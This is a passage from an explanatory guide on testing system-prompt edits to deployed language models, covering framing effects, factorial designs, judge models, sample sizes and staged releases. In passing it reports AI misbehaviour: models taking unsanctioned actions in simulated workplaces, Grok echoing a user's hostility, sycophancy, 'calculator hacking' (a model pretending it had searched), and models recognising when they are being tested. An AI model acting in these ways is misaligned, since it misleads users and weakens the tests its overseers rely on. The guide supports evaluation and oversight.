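| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

With no cards, four of the six models showed a bigger gap than the 50 points in the original human experiment. The cards usually reduced the gap. A loaded phrase may have less effect in a long system prompt than in an otherwise empty one, but the content of the cards could also explain the reduction. They mostly gave reasons against the gamble, which could have pushed models towards the certain option without making them less sensitive to wording. They also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, which may weaken the effect by itself.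 GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none, so an operator can't count on a long prompt to dilute a loaded phrase.

The gap also depended on the exact wording. Chandramouli and Gernand used Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the tested models, to write two paraphrases of four of the scenarios. With no cards, a model's gap varied by 7 to 50 points between wordings. Someone who tests only one gain version and one loss version could therefore be badly wrong about the size of the effect, as the bank was with its one friendly sentence.

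Wording can influence advice as well as choices. Chandramouli and Gernand summarise an October 2026 study of seven models in which researchers stated the same probability as a gain or a loss in high-stakes questions. The kind of recommendation changed in about a third of the matched sets. Most changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few were direct reversals. Converting the probabilities to a standard form first reduced the problem. An operator could try something similar by stating both sides of a figure, such as "right 95% of the time and wrong 5%".

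Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, draw on linguistics to divide the effects of prompts into three kinds. A prompt can affect how the model interprets the input (the frame), which information it treats as important (salience), or what sort of task it takes itself to be doing (construal). They tested each kind on three small open models.

In the test of frames, the models judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or did neither. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B recognised 81% of the contradictions. A prompt that emphasised contradiction raised this to 97%, and one that emphasised uncertainty lowered it to 54%. The contradiction prompt also made the model worse at recognising the other two relations, so overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.4%, and an operator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift.

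Prompts that changed salience had smaller and less consistent effects on which evidence the models chose. Construal prompts, which presented a question as, for example, a comparison or a chain of linked facts, had the weakest effects. This ranking is tentative because each kind of prompt was tested on a different task, with only one wording per condition. The prompts also specified what the models should concentrate on, so the changes were closer to direct effects than to the spillover from a tone or persona line.

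### Where a model differs from a survey respondent

Rugg needed a separate group for each question because people remember what they were just asked, and their first answer would probably have influenced their second. A model starts each new conversation without any memory of the last, unless the product adds one. A tester can therefore give the same model the same customer message under both versions of a prompt, so differences between respondents can't distort the comparison.

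Prompt writers can also collect far more answers than pollsters can. With 1,000 people in each half of a split ballot, the margin of error on a difference between percentages near 50% is about 4.4 points. With 20,000 replies per prompt version, it is about 1 point. But sampling one model 20,000 times is like interviewing the same person 20,000 times. The result is precise for that model and those test messages, but it is weak evidence about next year's model or questions the test left out.

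Familiar test questions are a bigger problem with models than with most people. The disease problem appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned the usual answers. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, most of the gap that remained for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o after reading cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. This could be because the scenario resembles the famous problem, or just because it mentions death. A tester can reduce this risk by writing new scenarios based on the product's work.

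Of the survey methods, the cognitive interview carries over least well to prompt writing, but asking a model to restate a line can still expose an ambiguity in seconds. If a prompt writer asks for ten restatements of "Keep answers brief" and they differ on whether safety warnings count as padding, the line needs rewriting.

Agreement between the restatements is much weaker evidence, because the process that produces a model's explanation of a line may differ from the one that shapes its reply to a customer. Models were also poor at predicting how training would change their own traits. The shop's model could explain, ten times out of ten, that a brief answer should always include safety warnings, and then leave out the warning about bleach when a customer asks for drain cleaner.

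## How to design a test of a prompt edit before release

To find out what an edit does, an operator has to run the model under the old and new prompts and compare the replies. For the invented hardware shop, which wants shorter answers, the steps would be:

1. Write down the intended change as a number. The shop wants its average answer to a product question to fall from 120 words to about 60.
2. List the traits that must not move, with a limit for each. The assistant must still warn customers in at least 95% of the conversations that call for a safety warning, and it must refuse the same requests as before. A trait battery, meaning a fixed set of test conversations that scores a model on many traits, can also cover traits that nobody expects to change.
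3. Write several wordings of the new line and at least one rival instruction, such as "Answer the question first, then add any safety warning."
4. Fix everything except the edit, including the model version, reasoning effort, tools, memory and the rest of the system prompt. The test should use the full text that reaches the model in the live product, because other software may add to it, as xAI's did in July 2025.
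5. Choose the test conversations, and keep some back for the final decision.
6. Run the old and new prompts on the same conversations, several times each.
7. Repeat the test on every model that will receive the prompt.

The operator should settle the first two steps before reading any replies. In a test of 30 traits, the scores for a few will usually change by chance, and an operator who already favours a particular prompt line may dismiss a real change as chance.

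### Comparing the same conversations

Running both prompts on the same conversations lets the operator see what happened to each one. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 revise prompts for smaller models, then counted the test questions that the final prompt fixed and the ones it broke:

net change = fixed − broken

churn = fixed + broken

Mitra and Mahmud tested GPT-4o-mini with an old and a new prompt on 49 questions about hearsay, a rule of evidence in American law. With the new prompt, 8 wrong answers became right and 9 right answers became wrong, so accuracy fell by only one question although 17 answers had changed. In five of nine comparisons, the number of answers that changed in either direction, or churn, was at least five times the net change. Some of this churn may be chance, since they ran each question only once per prompt. An operator can run the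 old prompt twice to measure how much churn occurs without an edit.

The same experiments show why testers should hold back some conversations until the end. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the questions used to select the prompts, but by only 5.2 on questions held back. Similarly, someone who rewrites a line until it passes the same 100 conversations will probably overestimate how well it works on others.

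Testers can introduce the opposite bias when they search for failures. If they adjust a conversation until the new prompt misbehaves, and only then try the old prompt on it, the old prompt will tend to look better even if the two are equally bad. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. They tried each change to their simulated workplaces on randomly chosen versions of the prompt and randomly chosen models. The shop could do the same by developing its hard conversations with both prompts.

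It also helps to include an edit that should have no effect. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) tested an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scores how well a person's CV matches a job, from 1 to 5. Adding one irrelevant "archetype" to the agent's shared rules raised the average score by 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.31. Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes lowered it by 0.03, and rearranging headings and sections lowered it by 0.08, both small enough to be due to chance. Extra length and a new layout are therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

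This evidence is modest because it covers only 12 job descriptions. The edited rules also affect the CV score fairly directly, so the archetype may have been more relevant than Lin and Liu suggest. But none of the agent's final recommendations changed, so a test that recorded only recommendations would have missed the shift.

### Removing one line at a time

Once a test reveals a fault, the operator needs to find the lines that cause it. The simplest method is to remove one line at a time and rerun the test. This requires one extra version of the prompt per line, but it fails when either of two lines is enough to cause the fault.

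Suppose the shop's prompt now includes these lines:

- A: "Keep answers brief."
- B: "Leave out anything the customer didn't ask for."
- C: "Talk like a friendly colleague."

The assistant omits the safety warning from 48% of the answers that need one. When the shop removes line A, the rate stays at 48% because the model still follows line B, which says to leave out anything extra. When the shop puts A back and removes B, A keeps the rate at 48%. Removing line C makes no difference either. The shop could easily conclude that all three lines are harmless, although removing A and B together would cut the rate to 8%.

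Adding each line on its own to a prompt that has none of them would expose this fault, because either A or B is enough to produce it. But this method misses faults that need two lines together. Removing lines one at a time does find those, because taking out either line stops the fault.

An operator can combine the two methods. For ten lines, this takes 22 prompts: one with every line, one with none, ten that each lack one line, and ten that each have only one. This would still miss some faults. For example, if lines A and B together cause a fault, and lines D and E together cause the same fault, adding any one line alone won't produce it, and removing just one line from the full set won't stop it.

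### Testing all eight combinations

A full factorial design tests every combination of lines. Each line is either in or out of the prompt, so three lines give 2^3 = 8 prompts.

| A: brief | B: nothing extra | C: friendly | Safety warnings omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Out | Out | 4% |
| In | Out | Out | 44% |
| Out | In | Out | 44% |
| In | In | Out | 48% |
| Out | Out | In | 8% |
| In | Out | In | 48% |
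| Out | In | In | 48% |
| In | In | In | 48% |

The main effect of a line is the average score of the prompts that have it, minus the average score of those that don't:

main effect of A = (44 + 48 + 48 + 48) ÷ 4 − (4 + 44 + 8 + 48) ÷ 4 = 47 − 26 = 21 points

By the same calculation, B's main effect is also 21 points, and C's is 3.

An interaction measures how much one line changes the effect of another. Without B, adding A raises omissions by 40 points, whether or not C is there. With B, it raises them by 4 points without C and by 0 with C, an average of 2. So:

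interaction of A and B = 2 − 40 = −38 points

The negative sign means that the two lines together do much less than the sum of their separate effects. The A–C and B–C interactions are both −2 points. The three-way interaction is the change in the A–B interaction when C is added, which here is −40 − (−36) = −4 points.

Textbooks usually calculate these figures by coding "in" as +1 and "out" as −1. As *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* explains, the column for the A–B interaction is then the product of the A and B columns. This usually puts interactions on a smaller scale, so the A–B interaction would be −19 instead of −38.

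A's main effect of 21 points is an average over prompts where adding A raises omissions by 40 points and prompts where it raises them by 4 or none. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of methods for medical trials, makes the same distinction between a main effect and the separate effect of one treatment. The shop should therefore read the eight scores as well as the averages. Omissions are rare only when A and B are both left out, so the shop has to rewrite both lines or add an exception for safety warnings.

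The design also uses every reply to measure the effects of all three lines. If the shop runs 200 conversations under each prompt, it can estimate each line's main effect by comparing 800 replies with 800 others.

### How often lines interact

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested five OpenAI models with every combination of three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. They tried each of the 27 resulting prompts on 164 programming problems. The persona went into the system prompt, and the rest went into the user's message.

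GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with a plain prompt. Based on its separate results with JSON (a common data format), an expert persona and a moderately urgent request, it would be expected to solve 85.4% with all three. It solved 73.2%. Jadhav and colleagues call the 12.2-point gap degradation, but the model did about as well as it had with the plain prompt and lost the benefit that some of the additions had brought on their own. Jadhav and colleagues also call the gap a three-way interaction, although it includes the interactions between pairs.

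The format and the urgent tone may have corrected the same mistakes, so their benefits overlapped. Overlap alone would not explain a score below the 79.3% the model reached with JSON only, but that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Across all eight combinations of three additions, the gap averaged 7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger evidence that the effects don't simply add up.

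*PRISM* (2026) found that instructions given to judge models interact. The study asked the judges to give more or less weight to two qualities of a reply at once, in all four combinations. On the textbook scale, the interactions were about a third as large as the main effects. An operator who tested each line separately and added up the results would often predict the direction of the combined effect but misjudge its size.

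A factorial test, which tries changes separately and together, can also show that an improvement came from something other than the prompt edit. *Knowing the Store* (2026) describes a memory system for agents. Its builders changed the index and two parts of the prompt in one redesign, then ran a factorial test of the three changes. The new index raised the score by 0.198, while the prompt changes moved it by 0.013 and −0.019, neither clearly different from zero.

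### Fractional designs for longer prompts

Each added line doubles the number of combinations, so testing every combination of ten lines takes 1,024 prompts. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) ran all 8,192 versions of a prompt with one optional instruction and ten optional examples. This was practical because the question was "3+2=" and they needed only the probability of the next token. Testing a shop assistant this way would take much more work, because its replies run to dozens of words and someone has to score them.

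A fractional factorial design tests only some of the combinations of lines. For *k* lines, it uses 2^(k−p) prompts, where *p* is the number of times the operator halves the full set. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, calls this a half-fraction when *p* is 1 and a quarter-fraction when *p* is 2.

The saving has a price. A half-fraction for the shop's three lines could consist of A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together, which score 44%, 44%, 8% and 48%. The estimate for the friendly line is then:

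(8 + 48) ÷ 2 − (44 + 44) ÷ 2 = 28 − 44 = −16 points

The shop would conclude that friendliness prevents missing warnings, when C's main effect is actually a rise of 3 points. In these four prompts, C is included exactly when A and B are both included or both left out. The design therefore confounds C with the A–B interaction, which means it gives only the sum of the two effects, here C's 3 points plus the interaction's −19 on the textbook scale. Running the other four prompts would separate the two effects.

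When an edit has more lines, an operator can choose to test a fraction of the possible combinations that confounds each line's main effect only with interactions among several lines, which are usually smaller. The table shows some standard designs.

| Lines | Full design | Fraction | What the fraction mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 prompts | 4 prompts | Each line with the interaction of the other two |
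| 5 | 32 prompts | 16 prompts | Each line with an interaction of four; each pair with an interaction of three |
| 7 | 128 prompts | 16 prompts | Each line with interactions of three or more; pairs with other pairs |
| 7 | 128 prompts | 8 prompts | Each line with interactions of several pairs |

The eight-prompt design for seven lines is a Plackett–Burman design, a type engineers use for screening. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (2026) explains that any two effects in a design of this type are either fully separable or fully confounded. The choice of fraction matters as much as its size. The table's design for five lines and the worked example in *Fractional factorial designs* both fit five factors into 16 runs, but only the worked example confounds some pairs with other pairs.

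Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, built a different kind of screening design for prompts that can hold only a few optional lines. They had 15 candidate lines, including "Think through this step by step", and put three in each prompt. They tested 21 of the 455 possible combinations, running each on 200 school mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B. Instructions to set up equations and to organise the facts in a table or list lowered accuracy.

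The study compared nine ways of choosing the 21 prompts and checked the results on new problems. For eight of the nine, a prompt made of the three worst-looking lines lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The three best-looking lines raised it by at most 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The model already solved about 83% of the problems without any of the lines, so accuracy had less room to rise than to fall.

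A small screening test can therefore find lines that do serious damage, which is mostly what an operator checking for side effects needs. But Xie and colleagues estimated only main effects, not interactions between lines, and a live prompt contains all of its lines at once. A fault like the shop's, which persists until two lines are removed, calls for a full factorial test, which tries every combination of the few lines that look suspicious.

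### Random combinations

An operator can also test many lines of a prompt at once by including or omitting each line at random in every test conversation, then comparing the average results with and without it. Järviniemi and colleagues did much the same with the features of their workplaces. Survey researchers use this method in conjoint experiments, where people choose between profiles, such as job candidates, whose features are set at random. They usually report the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one feature changes, averaged over the combinations of all the others.

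The method can easily handle dozens of lines, but a line's average effect depends on which combinations the operator includes. A's average effect is 21 points if half of the shop's prompts contain B, but only about 6 points if 90% of them do (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40). So the operator should keep most lines as they are in the live prompt and vary only the ones in question.

### When to use Shapley values

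The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff fairly among the players. For a prompt, the lines are the players and the score is the payoff:

Shapley value of a line = the average change in the score when the line is added, over every order in which the lines could go in

In the shop's example, the three lines can be added in six orders. A and B each get 20.7 points and C gets 2.7. These add up to 44 points, the full difference between the prompt with all three lines and the prompt with none. The method identifies both A and B because whichever of them is added first does the damage. *TracLLM* (2025) proves this more generally for texts in a model's input. A text gets a value above zero if it can produce the output alone or if the output needs it together with other texts.

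Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every combination, so it takes as many prompts as a full factorial. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses Shapley values to compare 100 adjectives, which have more than 10^30 possible combinations, too many to test in full. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain in *llmSHAP* that the method's fairness guarantees assume the same input always gives the same output. A language model's output can vary, so some of these guarantees can fail, and faster approximations can be further from the exact values.

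Shapley values are worth computing when an operator has to divide responsibility for a known fault among many interacting lines, for example in an incident report. They are a poor guide to choosing the next edit. Removing A from the shop's prompt changes nothing, although its value of 20.7 points suggests that removing it would help.

### Several wordings of each candidate

Each candidate line needs its own set of paraphrases. If the shop compares "Keep answers brief" with "Answer the question first, then add any safety warning", it should write about four versions of each and run them all on the same conversations. In a factorial design, it can pick one of a line's four versions at random whenever that line is in the prompt. This averages over the wordings without requiring more replies.

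*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) shows how poorly a single unlucky wording can perform. The researchers asked models to score pieces of research, and they recommend averaging the scores from several similar prompts. In an extreme case, averaging raised the correlation between Llama 4 Scout's scores and the target scores from 0.027 to 0.446.

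After choosing an instruction by its average score across four wordings, the operator still has to release one of them. It should pick a wording that scored about as well as the others and test that exact wording on the conversations it held back. If one wording did far better than the rest, part of its lead is probably luck.

### Choosing the conversations

The conversations used in a test determine which faults it can find. A random sample of real traffic shows what most customers will notice, but it may contain very few of the situations in which earlier prompt edits went wrong.

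| Conversations | Example for the shop | Fault they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of last month's questions, without names | A change in length or warmth that affects most customers |
| Hostile threads | A customer insults a shop worker and invites the assistant to join in | Copying the user's hostility, as Grok did in July 2025 |
| Long conversations | Forty messages about refitting a bathroom | Gradual drift away from the default persona |
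| Tool use | The stock search fails twice | Worse work between steps, a risk with Claude Code's length limit |
| Unrelated topics | A question about tax or a child's medicine dose | An instruction about one subject affecting all the others |

The operator should report the results for each group separately. If hostile threads make up 1% of the sample, a fault in half of them changes the overall rate by only half a percentage point.

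*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) shows that testing an edit on only one kind of task can be misleading. With generic rules added to the user's message, Qwen 2.5 7B passed 22 of 30 data-extraction tasks, up from 4. But its passes on questions about supplied documents fell from 26 to 9, a drop that a test of extraction alone would have missed. The checks looked for citations and expected terms, so some of the failed answers may have been correct but badly cited.

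Within a group, varying the features of the conversations in a grid helps to avoid writing 200 versions of the same one. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests sycophancy by crossing five subject areas, seven kinds of pressure on the model, two levels of stakes and three levels of user openness, for 210 combinations with 14 to 16 messages each. The researchers ran the messages on their own and after a long earlier conversation. The user's openness predicted the severity of the sycophancy better than the other three features did, which a test with only one type of user would have missed.

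To test long conversations, the shop can replay a recorded chat and generate only the last reply, so that both prompts are tested on the same text. But the assistant's earlier replies were written under the old prompt, and a model may continue in the same manner, which would hide some of the new prompt's effect. The shop can avoid this by having another model play the customer from the first message, though the two conversations soon diverge and are harder to compare. Using both methods on a few dozen long chats is more informative than using either one alone.

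*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh set. The fixed set lets the operator compare results across edits, and the fresh set shows whether the operator has just tuned the prompt to the fixed one. For a quick check, *RADE* suggests measuring how often the old and new versions produce different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. This check would miss the shop's fault, because it counts a reply as an answer whether or not it includes the safety warning.

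### Repeating the test on each model

An edit that is safe on one model can cause problems on another, even one from the same company. In the programming experiment, Jadhav and colleagues found that combined additions scored an average of 4.2 points below the prediction on GPT-4o but 1.3 points above it on GPT-4.1. Prompt length also matters, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that filling a simulated workplace with irrelevant material made Anthropic's models take more unsanctioned actions and Meta's take fewer.

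*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests automatically whenever the model version, the prompt or the supporting documents change. Operators need to rerun the old prompt each time too, instead of reusing its earlier scores. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next. The researchers suspect an unannounced change in the service, though ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure. If operators run both prompts on the same day, in random order, any such change will affect both sets of scores about equally.

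## How to judge the results and watch the model after release

After running both prompts, the invented hardware shop has thousands of replies to compare. It needs to score them, work out which differences are real, and keep checking the model after customers start using the new prompt.

### Scoring a trait battery

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) used a broad trait battery, scoring replies on 67 behaviours in seven groups: core assistant behaviour, coding, research, tutoring, support, creative writing and safety. They tested activation steering on three small open models, but an operator could use the same list to test prompt edits.

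Testing many behaviours was useful because steering one changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies, so an edit about length is a good reason to run the whole battery of tests.

A model can only show a behaviour when the conversation gives it an opportunity to. Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts, including vague requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline harmful questions.

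For most behaviours, a judge model scored each reply from 1 to 4. It received a one-sentence definition of the behaviour, the user's request, the reply, and a description and example of each score. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so a reply with a 60% probability of a 3 and a 40% probability of a 4 scored 3.4. This average can show shifts too small to change a whole-number score.

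Judge models make mistakes, and two that agree may be making the same one. A second judge from another developer ranked the replies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. Only four behaviours, including empathy and detecting harmful intent, reached the target of 0.70. The check was also not fully independent, because a language model drafted the human ratings and the researcher corrected them.

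Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. They agreed on 93.9% of classifications, such as whether a reply took a position or refused. Because some agreement would happen by luck, researchers often report kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.885, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 47% agreement. The judges' scores for political stance correlated at 0.92 with each other but only 0.74 with a human coder's.

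The shop should therefore have people label a few hundred replies for each important trait, without telling them which prompt produced each reply. It can then estimate how often the judge misses a failure and how often it flags a good reply:

measured failure rate = true rate × share of failures caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good replies flagged

Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the measured rate rises only from 1.9% to 2.8%, an increase of less than 50%.

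The judge's errors may also favour one prompt. If a judge tends to rate short replies as cold, an edit that shortens replies will seem to reduce warmth even when people notice no difference. The shop can check for this by comparing human and judge scores separately for each prompt.

A judge may also favour models from its own developer. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) raise this concern in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* about their own comparison of 15 models, which used an OpenAI judge. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI, so the check could not rule out a shared preference for OpenAI models.

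### Paired differences

If the shop tests both prompts on the same conversations, it can subtract the old score from the new one for each conversation and average the differences. If it generated several replies to a conversation with each prompt, it should first average each prompt's scores for that conversation. Replies to the same conversation tend to be similar, so counting them separately would make the result look more precise than it is.

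95% confidence interval = average difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of conversations)

Suppose warmth falls by an average of 0.15 points across 200 conversations, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The interval runs from −0.23 to −0.07, so warmth has probably fallen. If the shop had used different conversations for each prompt, and scores in each group had a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval would run from −0.31 to +0.01, which includes zero, so the shop could have missed the change.

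Someone should also read the conversations whose scores fell most.

### How many conversations to run

For failures that either happen or don't, the number of conversations depends on the old rate, *p*₁, and the new rate the operator wants to be able to detect, *p*₂:

conversations per prompt = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that an edit with no effect will produce a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test will detect a real change of this size 80% of the time. For a rise from 1% to 2%:

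7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 conversations per prompt

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

Even with 2,300 conversations per prompt, the shop would miss a true doubling one time in five. With the imperfect judge described above, it would need about 4,500, because the judge's errors make the measured rates closer together and noisier. Running both prompts on the same conversations usually reduces the number needed, since the formula assumes a separate set for each prompt.

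Some failures are so rare or serious that the operator hopes to see none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A model that shows no failures in 3,000 tests could still have a true failure rate near 0.1%. For a product that sends a million replies a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. Sheahan and Carroll use the same arithmetic to show that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one failure if the true rate is 0.003%.

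The rule applies only to the kind of conversation tested. If hostile threads make up 1% of the 3,000 conversations, the shop has tested about 30 of them. Even if the model fails in none of those 30, its failure rate in hostile threads could still be nearly 10%.

### Why "no significant change" is not enough

A small test can easily fail to detect a real change. To show that a trait has stayed nearly the same, an operator needs an equivalence test, a method that drug researchers use to compare generic medicines with the originals. The operator first chooses the largest acceptable change, called the margin. In the usual version at the 5% level, the prompts count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

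Suppose the shop will accept a change of up to 3 percentage points in how often the assistant gives a necessary safety warning. In its test, the rate falls from 97% to 96%. The table shows what the shop could conclude from tests of different sizes if it ran separate conversations for each prompt.

| Conversations per prompt | 90% interval for the change | Significant at the 5% level? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
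|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −4.0 to +2.0 points | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | −2.0 to 0.0 points | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | −1.6 to −0.4 points | Yes | Yes |

The smallest test shows no significant change, but a fall of 4 points remains plausible. In the largest test, the fall is real but within the shop's limit. If the shop is only concerned about a fall, it can check just the lower end of the interval.

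Operators should know how small a change their tests can detect, as the steering study shows. Ong and colleagues treated non-significant effects as zero, although their test could typically detect only changes of at least 0.10 to 0.12 points on the four-point scale. Where their results show a blank cell, there may still have been an effect, though probably a small one.

### Correcting for many traits

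If an edit has no effect on any of 67 traits, testing each at the 5% level will still produce about three false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 97%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it can miss many real changes. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method instead, which aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the changes it flags. It works as follows:

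1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the edit had no effect.
2. Compare each one with 5% × its position in the list ÷ the number of tests.
3. Find the last *p*-value that is no higher than its threshold, and flag it and every smaller one.

Suppose the shop tests ten traits and gets *p*-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and six above 0.2. The first four thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the method flags three traits. Bonferroni would use 0.005 for all ten and flag only one.

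These corrections suit a broad search for unexpected changes, but they make it harder to detect harm to the few traits that matter most. The shop can require each of those traits to pass its own equivalence test. Since a single failure blocks the release, the shop doesn't need to make each test stricter.

### Finding problems the battery leaves out

A fixed set of tests covers only behaviour that somebody thought to check. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for broader searches. An auditor model holds many conversations with the model under test, simulating users and tool results, and a judge model scores the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models from detecting the test.

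Petri's third version is more useful for testing prompt edits. Anthropic says an add-on called Dish can run the tests with a product's real system prompt and the software around the model. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool is independent of any AI developer.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is better suited to measuring one suspected problem. A researcher specifies a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely that behaviour occurs. Its scores correlated strongly with human labels and separated ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. The shop could use Petri to look for unexpected behaviours and Bloom to measure any that turn up. Neither tool shows how often customers will see a behaviour, because the test scenarios don't match the shop's ordinary traffic.

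OpenAI has tried to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on live conversations to check the forecasts.

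Across three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not clearly better overall than assuming no change, but they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live product. To check this, they had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations in the simulation and compared the results with live rates. An operator can run the same check with its old prompt before trusting a forecast for the new one.

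Real conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation, compared with 5.1% of those from the simulation and 5.4% of those from live use.

The study tested new models, so it doesn't show how accurately the method predicts the effects of a prompt edit. Operators without enough traffic can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it for OpenAI's models were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

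### Releasing the edit in stages

Even a good test can miss problems, so the operator should give the new prompt to a small share of users first. The software should choose these users at random and leave everyone else on the old prompt for comparison. Each user should stay on the same prompt throughout. The two prompts have to run at the same time, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in use than between models. Some of that variation may have come from system prompt edits.

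Suppose the shop has 20,000 conversations a day and a judge model scores all of them:

| Share on the new prompt | Minimum wait | Conversations | Highest plausible rate if no failures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 400 | 0.75% |
| 10% | 7 days | 14,000 | 0.02% |
| 50% | 7 days | 70,000 | 0.004% |

The first stage can catch only common faults, but it limits the damage they do. The later stages last a full week because weekend customers may ask different questions from weekday ones. The judge's scores matter more than customers' ratings because customers can rate flattering answers highly, as OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o showed.

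The shop should write its stop conditions before the release, when nobody has a result to defend. For example, it could stop if:

- the assistant gives even one customer dangerous advice about mixing chemicals;
- it omits more than 5% of the necessary safety warnings;
- complaints are twice as common as under the old prompt.

The employee on duty should be able to stop the release without asking the prompt's author. A person should still check whether a flagged reply is a real failure, but the shop can pause the release in the meantime.

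Daily checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If the shop runs an ordinary test at the 5% level ten times as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%. The shop can use a stricter threshold for each check or a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks. For a serious harm, it may accept more false alarms, since pausing an edit usually does little damage.

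To roll back, the operator restores the full text the model received before the edit. The operator should practise this before release. Conversations already under way still contain replies written under the new prompt, so the operator may need to restart them.

Failures seen in use can improve later tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, and turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations. It reports that improving the model's results on those evaluations made the model behave more safely in later use.

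### Monitoring from outside

Outsiders usually can't see when a company edits its prompt, but they can ask the product the same questions regularly and compare the answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test a way to do this, which they adapted from a method for detecting copied system prompts:

1. Ask several questions on a topic, many times each, and save the answers. Repeat this later.
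2. Use a separate program to turn every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the numbers for each period and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, shuffle the answers between the two periods at random and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
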